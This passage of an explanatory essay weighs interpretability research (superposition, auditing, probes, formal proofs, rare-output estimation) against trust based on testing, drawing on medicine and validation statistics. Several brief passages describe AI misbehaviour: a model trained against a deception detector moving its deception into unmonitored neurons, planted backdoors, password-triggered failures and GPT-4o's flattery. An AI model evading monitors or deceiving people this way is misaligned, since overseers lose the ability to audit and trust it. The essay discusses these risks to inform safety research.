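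It works because a feature can be a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of a single neuron. Two neurons give a flat plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still fit three features into it by spacing them 120 degrees apart:

- wheel = (1, 0)
- female = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the activity of the two neurons when that feature is present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pair and adds the two results. If the input contains only a wheel, the reading is 1 for "wheel" and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with 0 leaves the correct answer. If "wheel" and "female" are both present, their readings drop to 0.5 each, and if all three features are present, all three readings are 0. The arrangement is useful as long as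 the features rarely occur together.

Larger networks can represent features with much less interference. With 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 3%, so the network can represent far more than 1,000 nearly separate features.

This makes it hard to understand a network by examining one neuron at a time. The first neuron in the example has no single meaning because its activity depends on all three features. Anthropic compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until combined with others.

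Connections between neurons become ambiguous too. Suppose an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. Olah says the auditor would probably conclude that the network is biased. Now suppose that a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. That one weight could link any of nine pairs of features. The auditor can't tell whether the network associates women with nursing or the link is a side effect of connecting wheels to cars.

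Olah's tests allow for this, because the theory can be about directions instead of neurons. Researchers have to find those directions first, and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treats superposition as the problem to solve before pursuing longer-term aims. Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for the directions. Amodei reports that Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and if he is right, the researchers had found about 3% of them at best.

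### What people could do with the understanding

Olah sees auditing as the main use for interpretability. As Hubinger explains in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, developers would inspect a model before deploying it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

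Understanding how models work could also change how developers design them. Developers currently try many techniques and keep whatever scores well. Olah compares this to people building bridges by piling up wood, who don't realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge until they see a proper structural analysis. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, calls its version of this idea "intentional design" and wants to use it to steer models during training. Better design methods would probably also speed up AI progress. Olah accepts this downside and bets that the benefits are larger.

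Developers could also use reverse-engineering to give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. They could then reward the model for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. This is also the riskiest use, as Olah and his co-authors warned when they proposed it, because the model may learn to look transparent without being so.

Suppose a tool detects a feature for deception, and training penalises the model whenever that feature is active. The model can lower the penalty either by ceasing to deceive people or by shifting the deception to a combination of neurons that the tool doesn't monitor. Training favours whichever change is easier, and the tool gives a clean reading in both cases, so developers can no longer rely on it for auditing. Discarding models that fail an audit creates a weaker form of the same pressure, since developers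 keep whichever model passes.

Olah also hoped for what he called microscope AI. People would train a network to predict something, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so the network would never need to act in the world. As an example from biology, Eric Ho reports in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that the company could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete commercially with AI systems that act on their own.

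### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his essay, Amodei calls for a "brain scan" that is likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He supports restricting chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to catch up.

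Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". It is hard to say what would count as success, because "most" implies a share of all the problems in a model, and nobody has a complete list. Researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many an audit finds, but natural problems may be harder to detect.

Anthropic's later plans are less specific. As of May 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, doesn't repeat the 2027 target. The closest item is a promise that, by 1 October 2026, assessments of its models' behaviour will "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". Anthropic also promises to check its assessment methods on models it has deliberately misaligned, but it doesn't commit to any rate of detection. Its interpretability team's page describes applying the team's methods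 increasingly to real models and making unsafe behaviour easier to detect, also without a figure or a date. Anthropic doesn't withdraw the target in either document, and "by 2027" might mean the end of that year.

Amodei has meanwhile become more worried about running out of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he now calls for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

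### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers in this camp disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for something close to Olah's full reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that his team had moved away from that goal over the previous year. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view as being that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

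Nanda's team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret, then compare methods of extracting it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that detect a chosen property from a network's internal activity. He wants a portfolio of such tools, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

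The best reason for this approach is that researchers quickly find out whether their work is useful, and elaborate methods often aren't. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity, worked better there than more complex methods.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His best reason is that future models will probably be very different from current ones. Researchers can predict which changes will break a safety method if they know why it works, but not if they know only that it works. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger quickly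 exposes assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed.

Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by replacing a network's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts, then seeing how much performance drops. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign of how much room there is to improve, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that anyone will reach full understanding soon.

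A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is coherent, because no person can hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to a question doesn't give a certain answer, since something elsewhere in the network might override it, and ruling that out requires knowing the rest. Strong evidence is also difficult to get. If a researcher switches off one component to see what it does, others may take over its job and make it look unimportant. The commenter adds that anyone who settles for strong evidence instead of certainty is already doing pragmatic interpretability.

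Another commenter replies that pragmatic tools can only work so well, because the more developers rely on a signal from inside a model, the more they encourage models that hide it. This commenter suggests that a deeper understanding might be harder to fool, and thinks the main dispute is whether ambitious work can succeed in time. Both commenters want researchers to continue both kinds of work.

However, the pragmatic approach gives up part of Olah's original argument, which was mainly that readable algorithms would help people find kinds of problems nobody had imagined. Someone has to choose what a probe looks for, so it can find only kinds of problems that people have already thought of, although it can find them in situations that nobody tested.

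### Doubts about the whole programme

Some critics think neither approach is worth much. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejects most of 20 proposed ways that interpretability might help. He mainly argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. One participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) adds that existing explanations account for little of models' performance.

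In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie also suggests that deception could be so diffuse that no single part of a network is deceptive. A company can similarly mislead its customers without any one employee lying. A complete list of features could then miss the deception, and so could a search of Olah's imagined 0.1%. A full account of how the features interact might find it, which is an argument for the ambitious goal if anyone can reach it.

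In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) responds to several sceptical positions, including the claim that the best models are too complex for anyone to explain usefully. He replies that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on living things. Goodfire similarly argues that researchers can observe every number in a network and repeat any experiment. This is an advantage over biology, but it doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

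Interpretability researchers also disagree about how well networks can be understood. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Olah's remark that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". It also reports a claim by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, that networks may be far easier to understand than people had assumed. The essay warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may have misjudged what his finding means.

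Potts cites cases where interpretability led to better models, in response to another objection, that AI is an engineering field that advances by trial and error without much help from interpretability. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of visualising a network's layers to find an image classifier that beat the best of its day. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a rival type of network. These examples show that interpretability can improve performance, but the programme's main promise is safety.

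Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. He says that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe and that he has no success story to offer. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that began flattering users excessively in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible. Goodfire uses the same episode to argue for more interpretability, because OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off but had no tools to investigate. That is plausible, but nobody could test whether such tools would have helped because they didn't exist, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in selling them.

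Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would base his near-term judgement on their results. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

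## The case for trust without human understanding

Potts would rely on testing, but only in the near term. Some philosophers go further and argue that people don't have to understand a model to trust it. They would rely on careful tests of its performance, as doctors do with drugs. Some mathematicians and computer scientists also want trust without human understanding, but they hope to get it from calculations on the model's weights.

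### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for relying on tests in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue against him, but they report his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

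1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does.
2. A good trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody can explain it.
3. Doctors should therefore trust trials more than explanations, as they already do with many drugs.
4. An opaque model is like a drug with an unknown mechanism, so it should have to pass the same kind of test.
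5. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can follow it puts patients at risk, unless the simpler model has some other benefit that makes up for this.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

Medical treatments based on theories that people could follow have sometimes failed. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, but trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent the disease. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

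A randomised trial can show whether a treatment works without a theory of how it works, because chance decides who gets the treatment. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and even factors that nobody has thought of. Any large difference in outcomes is then probably due to the treatment.

The comparison between models and drugs is weaker. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that a drug's effect is often expected to carry over to similar patients outside the trial. A model's performance may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, where staff may use different cameras or label their records differently. A trial of a model therefore supports a narrower claim than a trial of a drug. London's conclusion could still hold if each hospital tested the model on its own patients, but that would cost much more than approving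 a drug once.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) also calls the comparison with drugs misguided and recommends deciding case by case whether an explanation is worth a loss in performance. London could accept that recommendation, since he objects only to a blanket preference for explainability.

Hatherley and colleagues mainly object to the assumption that a more accurate model makes patients healthier. Doctors may ignore advice they don't understand, even from a model that has done well for a long time, and studies have found that people do this more when a model seems opaque. Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, a black box is right 95% of the time, and an interpretable model is right 90% of the time. Doctors who follow the black box in half of cases will be right 87.5% of the time overall, while doctors who follow the interpretable model in 90%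 of cases will be right 89% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how the less accurate model could help patients more.

This objection is stronger against people who rely on accuracy scores than against London. As Grote notes, London wants trials to measure what happens to patients, and those results would also reflect any effect of doctors ignoring the model. But Hatherley and colleagues reported in 2023 that evidence of benefit to patients was lacking even for the most accurate systems. If they were right, those systems didn't yet meet London's standard for trust.

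Rudin and colleagues complain that fertility clinics use black-box models to help choose embryos without having tested the models in randomised trials. London would have the same complaint, but he would accept the models if they passed.

### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a model's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their theory, medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

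Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable:

- Its developers have compared its answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked whether its results depend on doubtful modelling assumptions.
- It has a record of successes and failures in earlier use.
- Experts in the field have examined and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can establish trust on their own. Suppose a hospital adds a second program to explain the outputs of a skin-cancer classifier. Staff now need a reason to trust the second program, and if it is also opaque, they face the same problem again. Rudin makes a similar argument against post hoc explanations, but she concludes that people should replace the black box, while Durán and Jongsma conclude that people can keep using it without an explanation.

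Durán and Jongsma's argument doesn't apply to a four-line rule list, because nobody needs a second program to explain it. They suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but this is a good reply only for tasks where a black box performs better. They also waver on whether transparency is needed. They present their theory as not requiring it, but at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

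Grote thinks the theory is too vague to use. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for medical models, and its formal definition only compares a reliable system with an unreliable one. If an old dosing program was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 56% might count as reliable by comparison, but no hospital should use either.

He also notes that a model that performs well overall may not be reliable in an individual case. A doctor who knows only that a model is right 95% of the time can reasonably be 95% confident in its answer. But if the patient has an unusual condition, the doctor needs to know whether the model took it into account. The doctor can check this with an interpretable model, but with a black box would need test results for similar patients, and there may be too few of them.

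Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups want to keep the baby safe, and neither a more accurate risk estimate nor an interpretable model would settle their disagreement.

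The independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder recommend to astronomers also provide evidence, but they have limits. Astronomers want faster ways to turn radio observations into images of black holes. They took until 2024 to publish an image from 2018 observations, and future telescopes will collect far more data. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to interpret the data than about opaque machine learning. A network trained on a faulty simulation could reproduce its faults, and a check that relied on the same simulation might miss them.

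### Opaque experts

Some philosophers argue that demanding an explanation from a model is a double standard, because human experts are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and his co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. A radiologist may sincerely attribute a diagnosis to a suspicious shadow on a scan and be wrong about what prompted it.

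This is a good reply to anyone who would ban every opaque system. But as Hatherley and colleagues say, it leaves open whether interpretable models have advantages that make them preferable. Grote reports another objection, that faults in a technical system come from design choices, so people need to be able to examine the system to correct them. A model's faults can also affect more patients than a doctor's. A radiologist's bad habit affects that radiologist's patients, and colleagues elsewhere may notice it, while a fault in a model used by a thousand hospitals is present in all of them.

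Doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although most couldn't fully explain how one works. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be responsible for their use of opaque models in the same way. This seems right if doctors know when a model is likely to fail, but blaming them would be unfair if the company selling it hasn't found that out.

### The robotic surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI would seem to be the easy choice for anyone who cares only about being cured.

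*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes a reply by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who wanted to talk about the other 10%. The AI surgeon might have learned from data with too many white men, and might do consistently worse for other patients. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Cured by the AI | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
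| Well represented in the training data | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Poorly represented in the training data | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The AI surgeon has the better cure rate overall, but a patient in the poorly represented group should choose the human surgeon. A trial that reported results for each group separately could show this without anyone understanding the AI, but only if someone had thought to compare those groups and had included enough patients from each. This is a version of Olah's worry about problems nobody thought to test for.

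Rudin and colleagues argue that the choice becomes moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon that is as accurate as the black box. Rudin and Radin, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, suggest that interpretable models may always be possible and that people "just have not been trying". But a patient who needs an operation before anyone builds such a surgeon still has to choose. Surgery also depends heavily on images, and Rudin's interpretable models for images are neural networks that people can follow only in part.

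Her reply is more persuasive as advice to research funders. If hospitals buy the black box as soon as it beats human surgeons, companies will have less reason to look for an interpretable version. A regulator could approve the black box for a limited time while paying for that search.

### What testing would have to include

Hinton's question takes the 90% cure rate as given, but in practice someone has to establish it. Good results on stored records aren't enough for London, who would judge medical models by the same standards as other treatments and preferably by randomised trials. A hospital that accepted his view would need at least the following:

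- A prospective trial follows new patients from the time the model is introduced. It compares their health with that of patients who receive the usual care.
- External validation tests the model on data from hospitals that played no part in its development.
- A statement of permitted uses tells doctors which patients, equipment and decisions the tests covered, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats.
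- Monitoring continues after approval, because patients and equipment change.
- Deferral passes uncertain cases to a person.

Monitoring can miss small changes. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong, and staff check 200 cases a month. They should expect about 10 errors, but chance will often move the number anywhere from 7 to 13. They would probably notice if the error rate doubled, because they would find about 20 errors, but a rise to 6% would produce about 12, which looks like an ordinary month. Staff also can't count an error unless they eventually learn the right answer.

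An imperfect model can be much safer if it defers to people on the cases where it is least confident. Suppose a model would make 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and 35 of them are among the 200 scans on which it is least confident. If doctors read those 200, the model makes 15 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to about 1.9%. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model can be very confident and wrong about an unfamiliar kind of scan, and then it won't defer to a doctor.

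Rudin and colleagues accept that a model probably doesn't need to be interpretable if people can verify or correct its work afterwards, as when it outlines the chambers of the heart on an image. A doctor can check that outline by looking at it, which isn't possible with a patient's predicted risk of death.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires both performance evidence and some transparency for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy,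 robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

None of these three articles requires anyone to follow the whole computation. A well-documented black box could probably comply, although "interpret" is vague enough that a court might expect more than a score and a manual. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could describe both without knowing what each parameter of its model does.

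The US Food and Drug Administration treats medical machine-learning models as devices. Grote says the agency places them in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines, so they go through the same evaluation. This approach is close to London's view.

US law also favours explainable software in one respect. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, and so avoids FDA review, if doctors can independently check the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so a black box that reads scans still needs evidence that it is safe and effective.

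### Proving what a network will do

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a model behaves correctly on every input in a chosen range, even if there are infinitely many. The toy network used earlier to illustrate Olah's tests is small enough to work through. In that network, A is the sum of the two inputs, B is that sum minus 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and the output is A minus twice B. Here an output above 0.5 means "exactly one input is on".

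With inputs of 1 and 0, the output is 1, which is correct. Suppose that noise can move each input up or down by as much as 0.1. One way to check that the answer stays correct is to work out the range of each number in turn:

1. The first input is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second is between −0.1 and 0.1, so A is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. Subtracting 1 gives a number between −0.2 and 0.2, so B is between 0 and 0.2.
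3. The output can't be lower than the smallest A minus twice the largest B, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The lower limit of 0.4 doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because it is below 0.5. The output actually never falls below 0.8, but the method combined the smallest A with the largest B, which can't occur together. A is 0.8 only when the inputs add up to 0.8, and then B is 0. If the noise is at most 0.05, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.7 and the proof succeeds.

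An exact proof considers two cases. If the inputs add up to 1 or less, B is 0 and the output equals their sum, which is at least 0.8. If they add up to more than 1, the output is 2 minus their sum, which is also at least 0.8. But every neuron like B can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a million billion cases.

Working with ranges avoids this explosion, but the ranges become too wide as layers are added. Suppose one layer takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and outputs their sum and their difference, which are both between −2 and 2. The next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those outputs, which gives back the original numbers. But a calculation that uses only the ranges of the first layer's outputs puts the final numbers between −2 and 2, twice the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide. Better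 methods track some of the relationships between neurons, but they need more computation.

Even a perfect proof method needs a precise statement to prove. An engineer can state mathematically that no small change in brightness will make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, though a proof of that statement wouldn't cover a stop sign with a sticker on it. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that a model never misleads people.

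### Estimates that need no proof

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for something easier to obtain than a proof. They want a computer to be able to estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure, and to revise the estimate when someone points out a relationship it missed. They call the basic rule the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

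𝔼[*XY*] ≈ 𝔼[*X*] × 𝔼[*Y*]

Suppose each input of the toy network is on half the time, and we want to estimate the network's average output. The average of A is 1. B is 1 only if both inputs are on, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼ under the presumption of independence. The estimate is therefore 1 − 2 × ¼ = ½. We can calculate this without running the network or knowing what it is for. If we then learn that the two inputs always match, the probability that both are on rises to ½ and the estimate falls to 0.

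Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. If we assume that whether one number is prime is independent of whether another is, a number near 10,000 and the number two above it have roughly a one in 100 chance of both being prime, so we would expect about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, so the estimate is rough over a short range. The same reasoning fails completely for consecutive numbers. It predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

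Christiano and his co-authors want to turn this reasoning into a program called a heuristic estimator. It would always give a best guess about a claim, based on the arguments people had supplied so far, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The estimator's guesses should behave like averages, be consistent with anything people had proved, and stay the same if someone added an irrelevant argument. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

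They sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously. Neural networks may also be a harder case than prime numbers. Training adjusts neurons to work together, so the presumption of independence may fail in the parts of a network that matter most.

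A valid argument can also make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect even a good estimator to avoid this. A company could exploit this by submitting only arguments that made its model look safe, so a regulator would need other people to look for arguments too.

### Rare outputs

Estimating a model's failure rate from its weights would be most useful for failures too rare to find by testing. If a model passes 1,000 random tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. A model that answers a billion questions a day could fail daily at a rate of one in a billion.

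Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of making such estimates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They chose particular words that small language models almost never produced on a given distribution of inputs, and tried to estimate how often each one would appear. They tested two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare word, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. If a search makes certain inputs 1,000 times more common than usual, each one counts for only a thousandth as much.
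- Activation extrapolation studies the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often it would reach an extreme. For example, if a word's score follows a bell curve and would have to be five standard deviations above average, the word should appear about once in 3.5 million inputs.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to avoid searching for failures, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause them. If a model fails only when it sees a secret password, a search may never come close to finding it. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the password, but the model's ordinary activity may contain no sign of it. The models had at most four layers, so the comparison may not hold for much larger ones.

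### Proofs that depend on understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and his co-authors brought human understanding back into mathematical proofs about models. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each number, there are about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all of them. This requires no insight into how the model works, but it is impossible for a model that reads whole documents.

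A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once. Suppose researchers find that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. If the model still gives the right answer in that case, one calculation covers every list with the same largest number. If their account of the model is wrong or incomplete, they have to allow for more interference, and the accuracy they can prove is lower.

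Gross and his co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the models worked, and more faithful explanations led to tighter limits. This suggests measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps shorten a proof without weakening the result. Once a proof is written, a computer can check it, so other people can rely on the result without understanding the model.

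But someone had to understand the model well enough to write the proof, so this method still involves the difficulties of reverse-engineering. Even in these one-layer transformers, small errors with no apparent pattern added up and weakened the bounds that could be proved. A larger network would have many more of these errors to account for.

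## What a good validation score shows

Nobody can yet prove how accurate a large network is, so its users judge it mainly by validating it on held-out cases. Rudin, Olah and London would all accept a low error rate as evidence, but they would disagree about how much it shows and whether it is enough for a high-stakes decision when nobody can follow the model.

### What the test guarantees

Validation supports one claim, that a model's average error on a population is probably close to its error in the test. This holds if the test cases are independent draws from that population and the developers finished the model before using them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution.

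Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 such cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1% and lower when *p* is higher. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. This means a perfect score on 3,000 cases can't rule out a failure rate that would produce about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

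The margin of error on a held-out score is calculated the same way for a four-line rule list and for Mistral Large 4. The model's complexity doesn't matter because the held-out cases play no part in choosing the model. Training cases do, so in Rudin and Carlson's formula for rule lists, the margin of error grows with the number of lists the algorithm could have chosen. Testing on held-out cases therefore lets people learn something reliable about a model that nobody understands.

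However, selective reporting can invalidate the guarantee. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 cases. If a company tests 20 such models, each on a separate set of 3,000 cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. Reporting only that model's result would be misleading, even though the result was accurate.

The cases also have to be independent. A hospital's 3,000 scans might come from 300 patients with ten scans each. If the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than 300 independent cases would, and the upper bound rises to about 1%.

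### Rare cases that become common

Even a sound test covers only the population it sampled. A model might, for example, misread every X-ray of a patient with a certain implant. If 1 patient in 100,000 has the implant, the chance that 3,000 test cases include at least one such patient is 1 − 0.99999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 3%. The developers will probably never see the problem, which causes only ten mistakes in a million cases in the sampled population.

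A clinic that treats people with this implant then adopts the model. The model is wrong about every patient with the implant, and they make up 5% of the clinic's patients, so it makes 50,000 mistakes per million patients. The upper bound of 0.1% was correct, but for a different population.

The developers would need about 300,000 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of including even one patient with the implant. Anyone who suspected that the implant was a problem could find the fault with a single X-ray. Olah's worry about unknown problems applies here, and it applies to simple models as well as large networks.

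Mathematicians can limit how far accuracy changes between two populations. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the standard form of the limit:

|acc<sub>*D*</sub>(*f*) − acc<sub>*D′*</sub>(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D′*)

Here acc<sub>*D*</sub>(*f*) is the accuracy of model *f* on the test population *D*, *D′* is the new population, and *d* is a distance between the two populations, such as the largest difference in the probability of any group of cases. For the implant clinic, this difference is about 0.05, because the share of patients with implants rises from almost none to 5% and the mix of other patients stays the same. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most five percentage points, which is what happened.

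In practice the distance is often close to 1. Suppose a new hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable pattern on every image, and no image in the old population has that pattern. The distance is then 1, and the formula allows accuracy to fall from 100% to zero. The scanner may not reduce accuracy, but the validation score can't show that.

### Shortcuts

Validation also can't distinguish a shortcut from the method the developers intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others work there but fail on held-out cases, usually because they fit quirks of the training examples. Shortcuts work on both and fail only on systematically different data, so held-out validation removes the first two kinds of rule but not shortcuts.

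Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

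A shortcut can add a lot to a score. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at hospitals it hadn't seen. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions.

Researchers often score such models by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose 30% of one hospital's 1,000 scans show pneumonia, and 2% of another's 1,000 do. A model that uses only the token and gives the first hospital's patients the higher risk has an AUC of about 0.76. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, so it can't help the doctors there tell which patients are sick.

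Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, so a classifier that relies on the grass will keep doing well however many ordinary photographs its developers collect. To expose the problem, they have to think of testing it on an unusual photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach.

### The asthma rule

In the pneumonia case that people cite most often in this debate, the dangerous pattern accurately reflected the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

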